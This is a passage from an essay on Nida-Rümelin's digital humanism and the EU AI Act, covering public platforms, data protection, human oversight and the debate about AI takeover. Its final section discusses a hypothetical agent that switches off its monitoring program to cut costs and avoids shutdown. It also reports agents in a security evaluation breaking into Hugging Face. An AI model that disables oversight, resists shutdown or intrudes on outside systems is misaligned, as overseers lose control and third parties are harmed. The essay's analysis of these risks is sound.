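Nida-Rümelin's most ambitious proposal is a public-service digital infrastructure for the EU alongside the commercial platforms. Its operators would follow the aims of public broadcasting instead of trying to keep people online as long as possible. He thinks it is not enough for the German public broadcasters ARD and ZDF to post on Instagram, because their posts then depend on a company's algorithm. He suggests that a public foundation could own the platform to keep governments at a distance.

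The case for it rests partly on the harm that commercial platforms do, and the evidence for that harm is disputed. In the study he says there is no doubt that their algorithms, in normal use, tend to reinforce some opinions and shut out opposing ones. A year later, in Buyx, he conceded that researchers disagree about how far digital communication endangers democracy. Bogner and colleagues write that digitalisation did not cause right-wing populism or conspiracy theories, though it gives them a larger audience, and that diagnoses of crisis are effective partly because they dramatise. Oldenbourg also calls the causal details contested, but notes that writers with very different views think the pursuit of attention damages debate.

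The owners' power gives him a better argument, one that does not depend on proof that feeds change people's opinions. Frankfurter Hefte's *Who Owns Digital Discourse?* says that Elon Musk used X to campaign for Trump and called for the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, to resign. It also calls for platforms that technology companies do not control. Even if Musk changed few votes, a democracy is weaker when one man can decide which politicians millions of people see.

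It is unclear whether many people would use a public platform. Oldenbourg finds the idea attractive but points out that people join a network because others are already there. An ambitious young politician reaches far more journalists on X than on the non-commercial network Mastodon. TikTok broke into the market, but building a new network is expensive, and so far only companies have managed it.

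The figures in *Digital Monopolies* also give reason for caution. In late 2019 the public broadcasters had 48 per cent of television viewing, but their own websites and apps had only 4 per cent of online video use. The 4 per cent understates their online audience because it leaves out what they published on YouTube, but it is still relevant to a platform that would have to draw people to a new site.

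Interoperability, which lets users of different services communicate with one another, could help a public platform attract users. Judith Simon called for it when the Ethics Council presented its opinion. If X and Instagram had to exchange posts with the public platform, people could join it without persuading their friends to move. Without such a rule, taxpayers might fund an expensive service that few people use.

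A foundation would not automatically keep politicians out either. ZDF was supposed to be independent of the state, yet in 2014 the Constitutional Court had to limit politicians and officials to a third of the seats on its supervisory bodies. An EU platform would need a rule at least as strict, because some member governments might try to control it.

### Data protection and the Corona app

Nida-Rümelin argues that German data protection burdens the wrong organisations. He says global companies keep misusing their users' data, while schools, research institutes and clubs have to meet standards that informational self-determination does not require. He partly blames this for Germany's delays in digitising its administration, running clinical studies and developing smart cities. He calls German practice highly dysfunctional in the summary of the Körber study, but only partly dysfunctional in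 the chapter. The milder claim is easier to defend. Denmark and Estonia have digitised their administrations under the same EU data protection regulation, so the regulation itself cannot be the main obstacle, though German practice may be.

During the pandemic he applied the criticism to the Corona-Warn-App. Phones with the app exchanged random codes when they were close together, and the app warned users if a contact later reported an infection. In a centralised system, a server compares the codes and health authorities can learn from the results, whereas in a decentralised one each phone compares them itself and the authorities learn much less. Kutschera recounts in *Die Corona Warn App eine Zwischenbewertung* that Google, Apple and the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, pushed for the decentralised version. The federal government announced on 28 April 2020 that it would adopt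 this version. In January 2021 Nida-Rümelin and the criminal law scholar Eric Hilgendorf published an article in the newspaper *Die Welt* whose headline said that German data protection was preventing an effective warning app.

These statements earned him a BigBrotherAward, a negative prize for offences against privacy. In the award speech, *Public Intellectual (2021)*, padeluun accuses him of repeatedly claiming that data protection was responsible for thousands of deaths. This is an opponent's summary, but padeluun, an activist with the association Digitalcourage, traces the claim to a radio interview, a television talk show and a news agency report. According to padeluun, Nida-Rümelin presented South Korea as the model, although the app there served mainly to enforce quarantine and the country needed a lockdown to control an outbreak in August 2020. German health offices, meanwhile, were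 working with paper and fax machines.

If Nida-Rümelin put it that way, he went well beyond the evidence, because nobody knows how many infections a different app would have prevented. He is right that the decentralised design gave epidemiologists less data. But the app was voluntary, and people who feared surveillance might have refused to install a centralised one. As early as June 2020, the subtitle of a paper by the government's consumer advisers called data protection only one of many challenges for the app (Dehmel, Kenning et al., 2020, *Die Wirksamkeit der Corona-Warn-App wird sich nur im Praxistest zeigen*).

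Legislators have since moved in his direction on health research, with a federal law of March 2024 that makes it easier for scientists to use health data. The strongest reason for caution, which padeluun stresses, is that data protection shields people from the state as well as from companies. A town may collect movement data to plan its bus routes, but a later government could use the same data to find out who attended a demonstration.

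### Monitoring pupils in class

Nida-Rümelin is much more cautious about data in schools. In Buyx he presents the Ethics Council's critical view of classroom analytics, the continuous recording and evaluation of lessons, which he says is widespread mainly in China. The council accepts that constant feedback can help teachers improve results considerably. If software shows that a girl keeps making the same mistake with fractions, her teacher can help her sooner. But the school must use the data to help her learn, not to watch or stigmatise her. A pupil who knows that a system is rating her attention may mainly learn to look attentive.

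The council again applies the standard of authorship, since education should enable pupils to judge and decide for themselves. Software may replace the teacher for vocabulary practice or arithmetic, as long as the personal relationship between teacher and pupil does not suffer. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in schools covers some of the most intrusive systems, but a school may still use software that records answers, clicks and working time. The council also wants schools to train their teachers in using AI, and warns that without training they may narrow their teaching and lose skills.

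## His case for European regulation and the dispute over the AI Act

Nida-Rümelin addresses many of these demands to the European Union rather than to Germany alone. In the preface to the 2022 English edition of *Digital Humanism*, he and Weidenfeld describe Europe as a possible alternative to the United States and China.

### Three strategies for digital technology

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe an American strategy in which companies build what consumers want, base their business models on marketing, and believe that their applications make the world a better place. In the Chinese strategy they describe, the state uses digital technology to control its citizens and stabilise autocratic power. They think there is "possibly" a European strategy opposed to both, and they see signs of it in EU documents on human-centred AI. They admit there is still "no clear-cut idea" of it and offer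 their book as groundwork.

At the end of the book's introduction, they present digital humanism as an alternative to what they call "Silicon Valley ideology". They argue that this ideology starts from the humanist wish to improve human life and ends in a technological utopia that leaves human beings behind.

This map is a crude description of countries. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent sell to consumers on an enormous scale, and American intelligence agencies have collected data from American platforms. The map better describes two dangers, commercial power and state power, which can occur in the same country, and a European law would have to limit both.

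The preface does not mention the AI Act, although the Commission had proposed it a year earlier. Still, the Act fits the idea of a European strategy. Hannah Ruschemeier and Jascha Bareis see it partly as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms and partly as an expression of the EU's own geopolitical and moral ambitions. But the Act is a set of rules, and rules mostly limit what others build. Nida-Rümelin's proposal for a public-service digital infrastructure matters to his case because without it Europe would regulate American and Chinese products while having few of its own.

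### What he has said about the Act and about a moratorium

His only known statement on the AI Act is a signature on *An Open Letter on the Urgent Need to Regulate Digital Technologies* (2025), which lists him among 409 supporters. The Digital Humanism Initiative, a network based at Vienna's technical university, started the letter in February 2025. Anyone can sign through a web form, and one entry reads "test test", so the list is weaker evidence of his views than an article under his name. But his entry gives his Berlin university, and his co-author Staudacher is also on the list.

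The signatories want the EU to fully enforce its laws on online platforms, "proceed forcefully" with completing the AI Act, and fully implement it in 2026. They reject the charge that these laws amount to censorship. They also call for common international standards and more European investment. They do not discuss any individual article of the Act in the letter.

The initiative turned the letter into a petition and presented it to the European Parliament's petitions committee on 16 July 2025. According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *In Defense of Dignity and Independence* (2026), all parties in the committee supported the petition, and the committee kept it open. The EU still postponed the high-risk rules a year later, the opposite of what the signatories had asked for.

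Nida-Rümelin has made no known statement on the postponement, or on the Act's rules about human oversight, disclosure or prohibited practices. Dorothea Winter, of the Berlin university where he is rector, criticised the Digital Omnibus while it was still a proposal. Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* reports her objection that the Omnibus treats human beings as "raw material for AI development", a judgement that should not be attributed to him.

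In the 2023 interview with bidt, Nida-Rümelin quoted Bavaria's science minister, Markus Blume, who had promised in a declaration of 26 April 2023 that the state would lead the way on digital humanism. He and several colleagues also called for new rules specific to social media in a newspaper article, which bidt summarises in *FAZ guest article on the importance of social media*.

His view of a moratorium on AI development is unknown. The idea became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. London Speaker Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, a notice of 2 May 2024 advertising an interview with him, includes the question of whether we need a moratorium until all ethical questions have been clarified, but not his answer. It also quotes him describing AI as "plagiarism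 machines without sources", which was harsh even for the chatbots of 2024 and does not fit agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

His principles don't settle the matter either. He and Weidenfeld call digital humanism friendly to technology, which counts against a general halt. He and Staudacher would immediately stop anyone about to build a machine that was really a person, but that is a reason to forbid one kind of project, and he doesn't think anyone is close to carrying it out.

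### His principles and the text of the Act

One can still compare his writing on people and machines with the Act's provisions, but the result is not his own verdict on the Act. The general outlook is very similar. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, AI should "serve as a tool for people", which is close to the central claim of digital humanism.

The Act's definition of an AI system is further from his view, because it lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" among the outputs. Nida-Rümelin holds that software does not decide anything, so he would have to count this wording as a small case of animism. The wording makes little legal difference, because the Act's duties still fall on companies, public bodies and other users.

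**Human oversight (Article 14).** The people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand it, stop it and override its results, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the Deutscher Ethikrat quoted Nida-Rümelin as saying that AI applications cannot replace human intelligence, responsibility and judgement. Article 14 has a similar purpose but only gives the supervisor the opportunity to judge, whereas Nida-Rümelin wants the supervisor to actually weigh the reasons. In the case of the woman whose job centre refuses her a retraining course, the software could fully comply with Article 14 even if the caseworker had only four minutes for the file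 and could not explain the refusal. A separate rule requires employers and other deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case.

Article 86 comes closer to his idea of responsibility. It gives people significantly affected by a high-risk system's result a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The job centre would at least have to give some reasons for the refusal, even if nobody had considered them before the decision.

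**Disclosure (Article 50).** Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This prevents simple deception, but animism also affects people who know they are using software. A lonely man may read that his chatbot is a machine and still believe that it cares about him. Nida-Rümelin objects to the aim of making technology "empathetic", which he found at Australia's national science agency, but Article 50 does not forbid companies to pursue it.

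The same article contains an exception that fits Nida-Rümelin's concept of authorship well. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and someone bears editorial responsibility. Under this rule, who answers for a text matters more than which tool produced it. But a company can also bear editorial responsibility, whereas Nida-Rümelin always traces responsibility back to people.

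Article 5 of the Act bans social scoring systems, which rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour or takes place in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. For example, a town may not refuse a child a nursery place because software has lowered the mother's score for returning library books late. The ban covers companies as well as public authorities, so it addresses both dangers he identifies. It is also consistent with his account of reasons, since an overdue book is no reason to refuse a child a place. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal as a high-risk use.

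**Emotion recognition (Article 5).** The Act forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's example of the dentist's patient who hides his pain supports this ban, although they use the example for a different purpose. If someone can feel pain without showing it, a camera that classifies faces may misjudge what an employee feels. The same objection would apply to software that infers emotions from written messages alone, but the ban doesn't cover such software because text is not biometric data.

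### Whether the Act is too weak or too strict

Supporters of digital humanism can welcome the Act and still find it inadequate. In *Between Principle and Practice*, Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026) assess it by the principles of Erich Prem, who heads the Association of Digital Humanism, rather than by Nida-Rümelin's. Prem holds that technology and humanity develop together, that people can shape technology, that it should protect people and the environment and strengthen democracy, and that humans differ fundamentally from machines. Mesarčík and Slosiarová find that the Act reflects parts of this vision, for instance in its attention to fundamental rights, but "only partially fulfils" it.

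Environmental protection is one example of this gap. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption but doesn't limit it. This is not necessarily a fault, since a regulation on AI systems can leave energy policy to other legislation. Mesarčík signed the open letter calling for the Act's full implementation, so he is arguing for improving the law rather than delaying it.

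In an early 2024 update to its *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), the Digital Humanism Initiative criticised the rule that an independent administrative authority, and not only a court, may authorise the police to identify people remotely in real time, because even a formally independent authority may be open to government influence. The Initiative still supported the Act and quoted Benjamin Franklin, who consented to the American constitution because he expected no better. Nida-Rümelin is not among the statement's listed supporters.

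Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who also rejects legal personhood for machines, is more satisfied with the Act. In *From Definition to Regulation*, Bryson (2025) calls it "a rock-solid piece of legislation" and defends the legitimacy of the process that produced it. She advised on the Act from its earliest stages, so she knows the process well but is not a neutral judge of its result.

Business leaders complain mostly about the burden of regulation. In June 2025 Stefan Hartung, the chief executive of the German engineering company Bosch, warned that too much regulation could slow AI in Europe, according to PYMNTS's *Bosch CEO Warns Overregulation Could Stall Europe’s AI Progress* (2025). The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) takes the opposite view and treats legislation as a condition of AI's long-term success.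 Neither source shows how the Act affects companies.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) based *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, on 15 interviews from September and October 2025, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and on a workshop with 15 participants. They deliberately chose a varied group of companies and civil society organisations, from sectors such as banking, healthcare and car manufacturing. Two researchers sorted the transcripts into themes that they developed from the material.

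Most participants supported the Act's aims, and companies generally liked its risk-based approach but had trouble applying it. They complained of vague definitions, having to document the same thing under several laws, and costs that weigh more heavily on small firms. Some themes in the interviews should worry the Act's defenders, such as companies avoiding high-risk products or calculating whether to break the rules. Civil society groups feared that "simplification" would weaken people's rights. Both sides wanted timely guidance and common technical standards.

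The study had too few participants to show how common any of these problems are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so much of what companies reported concerned their preparations and expectations. The complaints about overlapping and unclear rules are still credible, because companies and civil society groups both want clearer guidance. The study does not establish that the Act has made European AI less competitive, but it makes the Digital Humanism Initiative look too confident in calling the argument that regulation hinders innovation "demonstrably false".

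Two of the findings matter particularly for Nida-Rümelin. Participants described gaps in responsibility between companies that build on one another's work. For example, a small firm might adapt a large American model to sort job applications. If the model's maker withholds technical details and shifts liability to the firm by contract, the firm has to answer for a model it cannot examine. The other finding concerns monopolies. If compliance costs a large corporation little and a start-up a great deal, strict rules could strengthen the companies whose power he wants to reduce.

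He would therefore have good reason to accept simpler procedures for small firms, just as he wants lighter data protection duties for schools and clubs. Hacker and colleagues also propose postponing the high-risk requirements, and the EU has since postponed them. The open letter does not resolve this conflict. Its signatories want the AI Act implemented forcefully, but they also want the EU to adopt Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. According to the study's preface, the main aim of Draghi's report is to streamline existing rules.

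### Takeover fears and the July 2026 break-in

Other critics want the law to focus on the danger of people losing control of the most capable AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the Nobel banquet in 2024, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." In October 2025 he and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until the public consented and scientists broadly agreed that such systems can be safe and controllable.

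Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld connect such fears with much older stories, such as Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots rebel and wipe out humanity. They name Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who warn that robots will surpass human beings and turn against them. They distance themselves from these "apocalyptics" because digital humanism involves trust in human reason. They also describe the belief that software is conscious, makes decisions and pursues goals as a modern animism.

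Around May 2024, in *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin made the same objection to people who treat ChatGPT as a benevolent adviser. On this view, fearing a hostile machine and trusting a friendly one are the same mistake, since both treat software as an agent with intentions.

The objection does not answer Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on machines being hateful or conscious, though it works against films in which robots come to hate their makers. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a service running at the lowest possible cost. The agent finds that it could save money by switching off a monitoring program that uses expensive computing time. Unless its training or permissions prevent this, it may do so, and its supervisors can then no longer see what it does. Being shut down would also stop it from completing the task, so a sufficiently capable system might find ways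 to avoid that too.

Nida-Rümelin's own concept of weak autonomy is enough for this argument, since the danger lies in how a machine reaches a goal that others have set. Vesuvius, an example he and Staudacher use, has no autonomy at all, but Italy has plans to evacuate the people who live near it. A footnote in the introduction to *Digital Humanism* even reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that superintelligent software might spread like an uncontrollable virus, which can be dangerous without having intentions.

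In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR described in an August report. The incident counts against the expectation that software will stay within its limits because it has no will of its own. It does not show that the agents understood or wanted anything in Nida-Rümelin's sense, or that AI could take over the world. It also does not refute his view of responsibility, since people at OpenAI set up the evaluation and chose the safeguards.

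Many Germans also dismiss warnings about superintelligence as advertising by technology companies. Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*, replies that the industry sells superintelligence as a product but fights the warnings, for example with a campaign fund of 100 million dollars for American candidates who favour AI. This answers the charge well, though a company's motives don't determine whether a warning is true. The novelist Karl von Wendt raises a more serious difficulty for digital humanism in an interview by Heil, in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle*. He points out that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman signed a similar appeal in 2023 and knew very well how badly people judge new kinds of large risk. If people do judge such risks badly, trust in human reason is itself a reason to take precautions, because reasonable people allow for their own errors.

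The AI Act already covers part of this danger. The code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that providers of the most capable models must always examine. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction. While the code was still a draft, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible EU commissioner, insisted that threats to fundamental rights and democracy are also at the core of what providers must assess. In the final code, providers have to consider these threats when they look for further risks, but they are not among the four. These priorities fit Hinton's concerns better than those of Nida-Rümelin, who has written far more about democracy than about losing control of AI.

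For those who fear loss of control, the Act's main weakness is that it exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market. It also contains no general power to forbid the building of a superintelligence. Legislators could support such a ban without believing that machines have minds, as long as they concluded that the companies cannot reliably control what they are building. On Nida-Rümelin's case for elected politics, they would have the authority to act on that conclusion.
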